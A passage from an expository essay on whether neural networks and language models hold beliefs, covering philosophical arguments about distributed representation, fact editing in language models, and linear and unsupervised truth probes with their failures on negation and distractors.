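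A more specific suggestion is that the belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern the statement produces in the hidden units. In Network A, this pattern consists of four values, 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably percentages), which one can treat as a point in four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues object that people keep many beliefs for years without using them, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it with the next input.

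A lasting belief might then be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when it gets a certain input. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last long enough but deny that they are separate. Because the same weights underlie all of them, Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that the disposition about the train contributed to an inference while the one about the hotel did not.

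Egan answers that lasting and currently active beliefs do not need the same kind of explanation. The weights and training history could explain the lasting ones, and the current activation pattern could explain the active ones. She notes that models with sentence-like storage have a similar problem, because they cannot store a separate sentence for everything a person believes. On her account, an evaluator may be able to judge a belief while it is active, even if the weights can't be divided into separate beliefs.

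Network A is also poorly suited to showing the difference between an active belief and an idle one. It turns an input into one hidden pattern and then into an answer, so it has no intermediate steps in which a belief about a hotel could appear or fail to appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related reply, that networks this simple cannot explain even short-term memory. A network that reasons in several steps might activate one piece of information on the way to a conclusion and leave another unused, even if both are stored in the same weights.

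Other critics object to the move from step 2 to step 3. Egan argues that a representation can have effects even if it is spread over many units. Ramsey and colleagues would need to show that distributed representations have no effects, which they do not attempt. She compares this to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if the gene's chemical structure has no special role in biochemical theory. The example isn't ideal, because the mutation is a well-known change in a single DNA base, but she is right that something can be a single cause in one science and a complicated arrangement in a more basic one.

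Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenge the same step. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offer as a counterexample a concrete network in which, as Egan describes it, one can add or delete a single representation even though it is stored in a distributed way. Such a network is a counterexample only if the same parts are both distributed and separable. This needs checking, because some parts of a network could act separately while others spread information widely.

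The philosopher Andy Clark also held that individual beliefs can be causes in networks whose storage he called "inextricably mushy", according to Stich's reply to him.

### Whether beliefs need separate storage

In *Associative Engines*, Clark instead questions step 1, arguing that everyday talk of belief assumes little about what goes on inside a person. Stich explains in a review of the book that Clark borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that anything is a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Clark concludes that everyday psychology need not treat beliefs as straightforward causes. To exclude a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table, he adds that a believer must be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving that concept.

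Stich replies that his cat probably can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, although his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He also complains that philosophers, himself included, keep making claims about what ordinary people assume about belief without doing the research.

Egan cites research showing that children understand belief and desire by the age of six or seven, and she finds no evidence that they have any view about how the mind stores beliefs. Adults, too, agree on what other people believe while knowing very little about the brain. Unlike Clark, she thinks everyday psychology treats beliefs as inner causes, so a robot that Martians steered by remote control would have no beliefs of its own, however human its behaviour. But in her view everyday psychology does not require beliefs to be stored separately, so the discovery of superposed storage could not refute it.

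Lynne Baker made a similar point about knowledge in a 1992 review of Paul Churchland, who hoped to explain knowledge without propositions. In a passage quoted in *Eliminative Materialism and Neuroscientific Successors* (2006), she accuses him of confusing what knowledge is with the mechanism that encodes it. If connectionism is true, there may be no sentences in the brain, but that doesn't show that knowledge isn't propositional. The distinction seems right, since a person can know that the train is out of service whether the brain stores this as a sentence or as slight changes in a million connections.

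Egan and Baker give good reasons to reject the claim that distributed storage rules out beliefs, but they don't show that any particular network has beliefs that an evaluator could count, trace or correct. A network might know, in a perfectly good sense, that dogs have fur, even if nobody can change that knowledge without also changing the network's outputs about cats.

### Changing one fact

The practical test is to change one fact in a network and see what else changes. Network A is small enough to work through by hand, and it becomes even simpler if we remove the hidden units, connect the 16 inputs directly to the output, and make the output their plain weighted sum.

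Suppose the output for "Fish have eggs" is 0.3 and should be 1. The code is 11110000 11001000, so seven input units are active. One step of training that raises the weight of each active unit by 0.1 brings the output to 1. It also changes the output for every other statement by 0.1 for each active unit that the two codes share:

| Statement | Active units shared with "Fish have eggs" | Change in output |
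| --- | --- | --- |
| Fish have eggs | 7 | +0.7 |
| Fish have fins | 5 | +0.5 |
| Fish have legs (false) | 5 | +0.5 |
| Dogs have fur | 3 | +0.3 |
| Cats have gills (false) | 2 | +0.2 |

If the network's output for "Fish have legs" was near 0 before, it is now near 0.5, so the network no longer clearly classifies the statement as false. The change affects all 16 original statements, because every animal's code shares at least two units with the code for fish.

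Some outputs in the simplified network cannot change independently. The output for "Dogs have fur" plus the output for "Cats have paws" always equals the output for "Dogs have paws" plus the output for "Cats have fur", because both pairs use the same input units. If all four outputs are 1, lowering "Dogs have fur" to 0 must change at least one of the others. Hidden units allow the two sums to differ, which is one reason larger networks can store exceptions.

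A more careful change to the full Network A, with its hidden units restored, avoids the damage. Input units 9 and 10 are active for eggs and for no other property in the table, so their weights do not affect the original 16 statements. Fins use units 13 and 14, and eggs use units 9, 10 and 13. For each hidden unit, an engineer could set the weights from units 9 and 10 to half the weight from unit 14. "Fish have eggs" would then have the same effect on the hidden units as "Fish have fins", so the network would accept it. The network would reject "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", just as it rejects the corresponding statements about fins.

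This edit changes eight weights but none of the 16 original answers. So adding one proposition did not require the widespread differences between Networks A and B, which came from training a network on the whole set.

The new belief isn't fully separate, though. The network now processes eggs the same way as fins, so if later training reversed "Fish have fins" by changing the weights from the hidden units to the output, it would also reverse "Fish have eggs". The edit also depended on two input units that no other property uses, which makes this part of the code nearly localist. Changing "Dogs have fur" alone would be harder, since other statements also use each of its input units.

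### Forgetting the old when learning the new

The damage in the simplified network is a small case of catastrophic interference, in which a network loses much of what it had learned when it learns something new. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two, and it quickly lost the first set as it learned the second. People also forget, but a child who learns to add two doesn't usually lose the ability to add one.

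In a related objection, critics of Ramsey and colleagues argued that Henry can remember that the keys are in the refrigerator after simply being told, whereas a network like theirs would need extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues were untroubled, because their claim about such networks is conditional and remains true even if the networks are bad models of human memory. The objection does give an evaluator reason to pay attention to how a network acquires facts. Training on old and new examples together largely prevents the network from losing old facts as it learns new ones, but the trainer must still have the old examples.

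Catastrophic interference is evidence against separate beliefs only if it persists under a method designed to preserve the network's other facts. Ordinary training on a new fact changes the weights without accounting for the effect on those other facts. The edit with eight weights worked because it accounted for that effect.

### Editing facts in language models

Researchers have tried gentler methods on language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. A method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 treats a layer of weights as a kind of lookup table. The activation pattern for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, is the key, and the layer's response to it helps the model recall facts about that subject. The method calculates a small change to the weights that gives this key a new response, for example one that makes the model place the tower in Rome, while disturbing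 the responses to other keys as little as possible. This is much like the edit to Network A, except that a trained model has no input units reserved for the Eiffel Tower.

To find out whether the edit changed a belief, an evaluator has to test more than the edited sentence. If the model now believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also give Rome as the location when the question is worded differently, place the tower in Italy, and stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. Its answer about where the Louvre is should stay the same.

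In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues argue that model editing works much less well in realistic use than earlier tests suggested. Many of those tests gave the model the correct answer so far at each step, so it only had to predict the next piece. Without this help, a single early mistake can spoil the whole answer. They also found that performance broke down when they made many edits one after another, a problem related to the catastrophic interference seen in earlier networks.

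A further difficulty is that facts are logically related. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changed the facts that depend on it. Existing methods often failed to make these related changes, so the edit changed the answer to one question without giving the model a fact it could use elsewhere. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, which suggests that the models could infer many of its consequences when the prompt contained it.

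These are the main outcomes that an evaluator could see after editing one fact:

| What changes | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Rewordings and logical consequences, but little else | The network can hold this fact as a separate belief |
| Only the answer to the edited question | The edit changed a response rather than a belief |
| Similar facts that are logically independent | The network stores these facts together, or the method is too crude to separate them |
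| Many unrelated facts | Strong evidence against separate beliefs if careful methods keep giving this result |

A bad result isn't conclusive, since a better method might succeed on the same network. The first row is the best evidence for a separate belief, but it is also limited. The edit to "Fish have eggs" would pass even though most other statements in Network A remain closely entangled. Success with one fact shows only that the network can hold that fact separately after the edit. An evaluator who wants to count beliefs needs a broad sample of facts, including some that the network learned in training and the editor then removes.

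Deleting a belief can also show, though less directly, whether it was active in an inference. If Clouseau no longer concludes that the butler is lying after his belief about the train is deleted, the conclusion depended on that belief. If he still reaches the conclusion, he may never have used the belief about the train, or he may have used it the first time and relied on his belief about the hotel after the deletion.

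## Decoding truth judgements from activation patterns

Deleting Clouseau's belief about the train helps only an evaluator who already knows which belief to delete. It would be quicker to show a network a statement and read from its activation pattern whether it treats the statement as true. Researchers build probes to do this. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the task to telling from a brain scan alone whether someone thinking about a claim believes it.

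This avoids part of the problem that Thagard raised. The activation pattern doesn't need linguistic form, because the evaluator supplies the sentence and the pattern only has to encode a judgement of whether it is true. But the decoded judgement has to be the network's own, and most of the difficulties with probes concern whether it is.

### Fitting and testing a probe

The evaluator starts with statements that are indisputably true or false, in roughly equal numbers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives examples from this collection, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false).

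The evaluator next runs each statement through the network and records an activation pattern. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new activation pattern for each token. In most current models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the evaluator usually records the pattern at or near the last token, where it can contain information from the whole statement.

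The evaluator then fits the probe. The simplest way is to average the patterns of the true statements, average the patterns of the false ones, and subtract:

direction = mean pattern of true statements − mean pattern of false statements

The result is a candidate truth direction, a line through the space of activation patterns along which true and false statements separate. To score a new statement, the evaluator multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. A high score means "true". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced this method for identifying truth directions and found that it did so better than other linear probes. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability that the statement is true and adjusts the direction until the probabilities are close to the labels.

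A probe's success on the statements used to fit it is only weak evidence that it tracks truth, so the evaluator should test it on other statements, then on other topics, and then on other grammatical forms. A common measure is the AUROC, the share of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one gets the higher score. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for one that does no better than chance, and 0 for one that gets every pair backwards.

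Finally, the evaluator intervenes on the activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then moved the activation pattern from the true side of the direction to the false side and measured the probabilities again. If these changes systematically make the answers worse, later layers are using the information that the probe found. It makes sense to also try random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance could spoil an answer.

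### A probe that gets "not" wrong

Testing probes on other grammatical forms matters because a single "not" is enough to make some of them fail. A toy network with two units shows how. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The first unit's activation is t and the second's is tp.

The product tp is +1 if the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but the second unit is +1 because Paris is in France.

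Suppose the evaluator fits a probe on affirmative sentences only. The true ones all give the pattern (1, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1), so the difference between the means points in the direction (1, 1). Logistic regression would find the same direction. If the second unit's values are doubled, so that the pattern is (t, 2tp), the probe finds the direction (1, 2) instead.

| Sentence | Pattern (t, tp) | Score along (1, 1) | Pattern (t, 2tp) | Score along (1, 2) |
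| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

Both probes classify every affirmative sentence correctly. The first gives every negated sentence a score of 0, while the second classifies every negated sentence incorrectly. More generally, if the second unit has the activation k × tp, a negated sentence gets a score of t × (1 − k²), so the probe classifies negated sentences correctly when k is smaller than 1 and incorrectly when k is larger.

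In both versions, the first unit encodes whether each sentence is true, so the information was present even though the probe failed to detect it. Adding negated sentences to the training set fixes the probe, because the second unit then averages 0 for both true and false sentences, and the difference between the means points along the first unit only.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure in a real model. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a language model with 60 layers, using activation patterns from three of its last layers. As in the original study, they trained the probes on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining one. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second attempt, they added the affirmative statements on the test topic to the training set. They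 also added 550 negated statements about companies when testing on scientific facts, and negated scientific facts when testing on companies.

| Layer | Facts, affirmative | Facts, negated | Facts, negated, after extra training | Companies, affirmative | Companies, negated | Companies, negated, after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 57% |
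| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 43% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 50 percent. The probes often did worse than that, as in the toy network with k above 1. The extra training helped less than we would expect from the toy network. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

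A more recent test shows that a probe's ability to generalise depends on its layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on other sentences of that kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored the false sentence above the true one in nearly every true-false pair. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

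The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the patterns lay along a direction that flips with "not", like the toy network's second unit, and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 at layer 7 and about 0.33 each at layer 12, after which the second share was larger. In the toy network, the ratio of the first share to the second is k², which would be about 3.8 at layer 7 and 1 at layer 12. The toy network is crude, but it predicts reversed verdicts in earlier layers and correct ones in later layers, as Poulis and colleagues found. A plausible explanation is that the model first links Paris with France and only later processes the "not".

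Depth alone doesn't explain the older failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Their model, statements and probes, which were small multilayer networks, also differed from those in the later study, and it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. Anyone decoding truth judgements from a network should at least train probes on both affirmative and negated sentences and compare many layers.

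### Searching without labels

All of these probes learn from human-written labels, which limits them to questions people can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The evaluator turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation pattern for each. One obvious difference between the two patterns is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the evaluator subtracts the average "Yes" pattern from every "Yes" pattern and the average "No" pattern from every "No" pattern. A probe then assigns each member of the pair a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe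 to make the following penalty as small as possible:

penalty = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is the consistency condition that the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The penalty is 0 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

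The penalty doesn't depend on the correct answers, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues took whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which means the method can't score below 50 percent.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested probes trained without labels on ten sets of questions and six models. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on nine of the ten sets. The probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions before each new question. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model apparently still held information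 about the right answers while it imitated the wrong ones.

These results are encouraging, but the consistency condition may have had little to do with them. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could assign the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "No" version a probability of 0 whenever the question begins with a vowel, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its penalty would be 0. It would correctly answer "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" but would also answer "Yes" to "Is 22+59=237?".

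The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does find by having the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods did well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the contrast-consistent probes instead distinguished the two words with 100 percent accuracy. Two other unsupervised methods also sorted the prompts by the added word.

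Real data won't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the next two experiments used opinions. In one, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the other, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where the prompt didn't include Alice's answer, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the answer she would have given. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly identified the correct topic.

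Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the patterns. They point out that the probes may have detected whether the opinion in the prompt and the proposed answer used the same word, rather than Alice's opinion itself. Either way, the probes were not measuring the model's own view of the review. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption similarly. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two patterns, and the method then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

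Levinstein and Herrmann had already seen the method fail without added distractions. On simple statements and their negations, their contrast-consistent probes met the consistency condition almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the average activations.

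### How far a truth direction carries

A probe trained on statements about cities is of little use for judging a network's medical information unless it also works on other subjects. Any probe may also owe part of its accuracy to the wording of the test sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this by training a second classifier on the words alone, without the network, and testing it on the same sentences. Only the probe's accuracy above that of the second classifier counts in its favor.

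By this standard, some of Marks and Tegmark's results hold up very well. They trained probes on two sets of number comparisons, one with "larger than" and one with "smaller than", and then tested them on statements about Spanish and English words. The probes scored 0.97 in both a 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49, so wording alone can't explain the probes' performance.

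The probes did much worse when they were trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences. The probe for the smaller model scored 0.07 and the one for the larger model 0.55. The floor was 0.00, presumably because a cue such as a large first number goes with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. This resembles the toy network, with "smaller" acting as "not". A probe seems to need training on both a relation and its opposite to separate truth from features that happen to accompany it.

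Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to assess. Probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negated sentences and on pairs of facts joined with "and", but largely failed on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Training on harder sentences didn't solve the problem, since a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the patterns for the longer lists did contain information about truth, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did worse on two operations and worse still on three.

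These experiments cover only linear probes at the last token, in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, small by present standards. Harder statements were also longer. Even so, the experiments help explain why truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to difficult question sets, a finding Poulis and colleagues cite from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Difficult questions may need more intermediate steps.

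The prompt also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts in early and middle layers were almost at right angles to those found without the question, but different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding a question also helped some probes generalise. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic worked poorly on facts about cities without a question, but its average AUROC was 0.96 with one.

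A person can read a sentence without deciding whether it is true. If networks are similar, a probe applied to a bare statement may detect associations between its words, while a probe applied after asking the network whether the statement is true detects something closer to a judgement. An evaluator who wants to know what the network accepts as true therefore has good reason to ask it before probing, and should report the prompt with the result.

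### True, accepted or commonly said

A probe that works across subjects and sentence forms could still be detecting what is true, what the network treats as true, or what people commonly say. The usual test sentences don't separate these possibilities. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, most networks treat it as true, and people commonly say it. Levinstein and Herrmann list other candidates that would pass the same tests, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners".

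The need for undisputed labels makes the problem worse, because it excludes many statements on which truth and common opinion could differ. Mistakes in the labels also make it worse. Azaria and Mitchell's collection labels the statement that humans have five senses as true. Many people say this, but it isn't clearly true, and a probe that detects common opinion is scored as correct for agreeing with that label.

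To separate what is true, what people say, and what the network treats as true, the evaluator needs statements on which they differ. Popular myths separate truth from what people say. An edit to the network like the one that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome separates what the network treats as true from the other two, if it changes the network's belief and not just one answer.

| Statement | A probe for truth | A probe for what the network treats as true | A probe for what people say |
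| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon (the network answers correctly that it isn't) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (after a successful edit) | accepts | rejects | accepts |

Some philosophers doubt that the middle column applies to language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that being able to predict the word "Burundi" in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour doesn't amount to knowing where Burundi is. On this view, a model trained to continue texts holds information only about what people say.

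Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, but tracking the truth helped, and humans do it in at least some areas. Similarly, a model that has to predict texts about Burundi might do better if it represents where Burundi is. Their reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. Shanahan's distinction is still a useful warning, because a model that predicts texts well will also need to represent common errors well.

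A probe that detects truth itself may reveal little about the network. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing everything the uncle says, this person makes excellent forecasts. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes, and he loses money by acting on his own beliefs. A probe can likewise extract accurate verdicts from a pattern that the network uses in some other way. So if a probe is right wherever the network goes wrong, the evaluator should doubt that it measures what the network believes.

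### Facts a network ranks correctly but does not state

A probe that outperforms the network's answers could also mean that the network holds information it fails to express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score ÷ all pairs

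One can compute this share with external scores, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, or with an internal score from a probe. By their definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a larger share than every external score.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as correct, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each correct answer with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to produce "BMW" than any other answer, and ranking the answers by these probabilities put the correct one higher in only three pairs. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability of "True", five pairs were right, compared with all eight for the probe.

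The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced 1,000 sampled answers, and another language model marked them. The researchers trained the probe, a linear classifier, on other questions, mostly ones that the model answered correctly. The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

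For 56 percent of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the correct answer to these samples by hand, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9 percent of all questions. Similarly, people with a name on the tip of their tongue recognise it when someone else says it.

The probe's success doesn't quite show that the model itself recognises correct answers, though. The probe was trained on labelled answers and the external scores were not, so part of the gap may come from what the probe learned about good answers in general. The researchers kept the test facts out of the training questions, so the probe is unlikely to have simply memorised them. A perfect ranking can also come with low probabilities. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065.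 If we counted only answers above 0.5 as beliefs, the model would have no belief about who made the bus.

Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When the candidates always included the correct answer, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. An evaluator should therefore report stated answers and internal rankings separately, because users get only the stated answers, while someone with access to the network's activations could also use the rankings.

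### Four standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree and accept that language models may have no states that meet them.

| Standard | What to check | Why it isn't enough alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Are the decoded verdicts mostly right where the network should know the answer? | Common opinion is also mostly right about such facts |
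| Coherence | Do verdicts stay the same under rewording, flip under negation, and fit together when sentences are combined? | Many other features are just as consistent |
| Uniformity | Does one method of decoding work across subjects? | Another feature could be equally widespread |
| Use | Does changing the state change the network's outputs as a change of belief should? | The state could matter to the outputs in some other role |

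The standard of accuracy works like the charity an interpreter shows a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but allows for mistakes about harder ones, such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, not true. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains a network's success less well. Their standards therefore leave open whether a belief is justified.

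*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models pass more consistency checks when asked about the same belief in several ways. These checks cover only the models' answers, so researchers need to check the consistency of a probe's classifications separately.

Uniformity matters partly for the evaluator's convenience. A network that stored truth in a different place for every subject might still keep track of it, but nobody could decode its truth judgements on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more complicated decoding method, such as one that reads later layers for more complex sentences, if it worked generally. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activation patterns using units that may have clearer meanings, might supply one. For now, the results on counting and arithmetic suggest that a single direction at a single layer doesn't decode truth uniformly across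 subjects.

Changing the model's answer to "true or false?" is not enough to meet the standard of use, because the direction might only control which of the two words the model outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at the model's decisions. If the evaluator pushed the pattern for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side, and the model then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that would be much better evidence that the model had relied on the belief. Few such tests exist so far, because it is often unclear how a given belief should affect a model's output.

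Researchers can also study use through a model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were accurate enough in highly capable models that Smolin considers it useful to describe those models as having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein had been sceptical that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Probing and behavioural inference could support each other, since a probe whose readings agree with beliefs inferred from behaviour is more credible than one that has only passed a test of accuracy.

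The standards also make reliability harder to measure. If a state counts as a belief partly because its verdicts are true, those verdicts can't also be evidence that the network's beliefs are reliable. The evaluator should use one set of facts to choose the probe and a different set to calculate Goldman's ratio. Even then, the ratio covers only the statements the evaluator thought of presenting, which may be a poor sample of what the network would accept.

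The probe's mistakes also affect the ratio. Suppose a network accepts 500 of 1,000 statements, 400 of them true, and rejects the other 500, 100 of them true. Its reliability is 80 percent. A probe that misreads one judgement in ten at random will report as accepted 450 of the accepted statements, including 360 true ones, and 50 of the rejected ones, including 10 true ones. The evaluator will calculate 370 ÷ 500, or 74 percent. If the probe detects truth instead of acceptance, it will report exactly the 500 true statements as accepted, and the same network will appear to be 100 percent reliable.

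## Measuring accuracy and reliability without sentences

A probe can recover a truth judgement only from a network that makes one. A network that sorts photographs of faces may never represent anything a person could assert or deny, and the same may be true of the neural network a dog uses to swim. An evaluator who finds no sentences in such a network can still score its representations by comparing its activation patterns with the things they stand for, or score its performance by counting how often it gets its task right.

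### Knowledge that nobody has put into sentences

Either score matters to epistemology only if there can be knowledge without propositions. The traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief seems to rule this out. In a chapter of Fetzer's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1991, not Goldman's book of the same title), William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen point out that every part of the definition involves propositions, including justification, which philosophers usually understand as an argument made of propositions.

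One argument for looking beyond sentences begins with skills. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a person can know how to do something, such as read a map, without being able to state what they know. Perception provides other examples. A physicist looks at an apparatus and sees an X-ray tube, where a layperson sees glass and metal. Science students can memorise the textbook fairly easily, but they also need time in a laboratory to learn to see what practitioners see.

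In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's view, there was no account of what changes in a person who acquires such knowledge. They offer a small network as a model. Its eight input units connect directly to eight output units, and it learns to give the right "name", a pattern of eight positive and negative values, for cups, buckets, hats and shoes. During training, the trainer randomly distorts every input and every target. After 50 rounds of training, Bechtel and Abrahamsen reversed the sign of one input value for each object, and 31 of the 32 output values still had the correct sign, even though the network's 64 weights contain no definition of a cup.

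This shows that a system can recognise things without stored propositions, but not that people do it that way. Bechtel and Abrahamsen leave open how much human knowledge is of this kind. Paul Churchland goes further in *What Happens to Reliabilism When It Is Liberated from the Propositional Attitudes?* (2007). He claims that the great bulk of human knowledge has nothing to do with propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or doubting that something is the case. He admires Goldman's reliabilism and wants to apply it to representations that aren't beliefs, so he needs a substitute for truth.

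### Churchland's maps

His substitute is representational success, which Guarini and colleagues explain using a map. A good street map puts places close together on paper if they are close together in the city. In a network with 60 hidden units, each face's activation pattern is a point in a 60-dimensional space. Training rearranges these points, and the space is representationally successful if the distances between them match the similarities between the faces. On this view, knowledge can be defined without mentioning belief or truth, since a network has knowledge if its mechanism for producing activation patterns reliably produces successful ones.

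Churchland also calls the information in a network's weights its theory. Two networks have the same theory if the distances between their points match, even if their weights differ completely. This would answer the worry that believers with different weights have nothing in common.

Successes are hard to count when accuracy depends on the distances between points. A single belief can be true, but a single point can be placed correctly only relative to other points, so success belongs to the arrangement as a whole. This makes it unclear what a mechanism with 90 percent reliability gets right 90 percent of the time. An evaluator could count a pattern as successful if its distances to a fixed set of other patterns are correct within some tolerance, but would have to choose both the set and the tolerance.

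### Equal scores from different maps

Guarini and colleagues tested Churchland's proposal on networks that classify faces as male or female. They used 89 photographs, having lost 12 of the original 101 to file corruption. Each photograph had 64 × 91 pixels, so each network had 5,824 input units, one for each pixel's shade of grey. Each network also had 60 hidden units and one output unit. An output above 0.5 counted as "male" and one below as "female".

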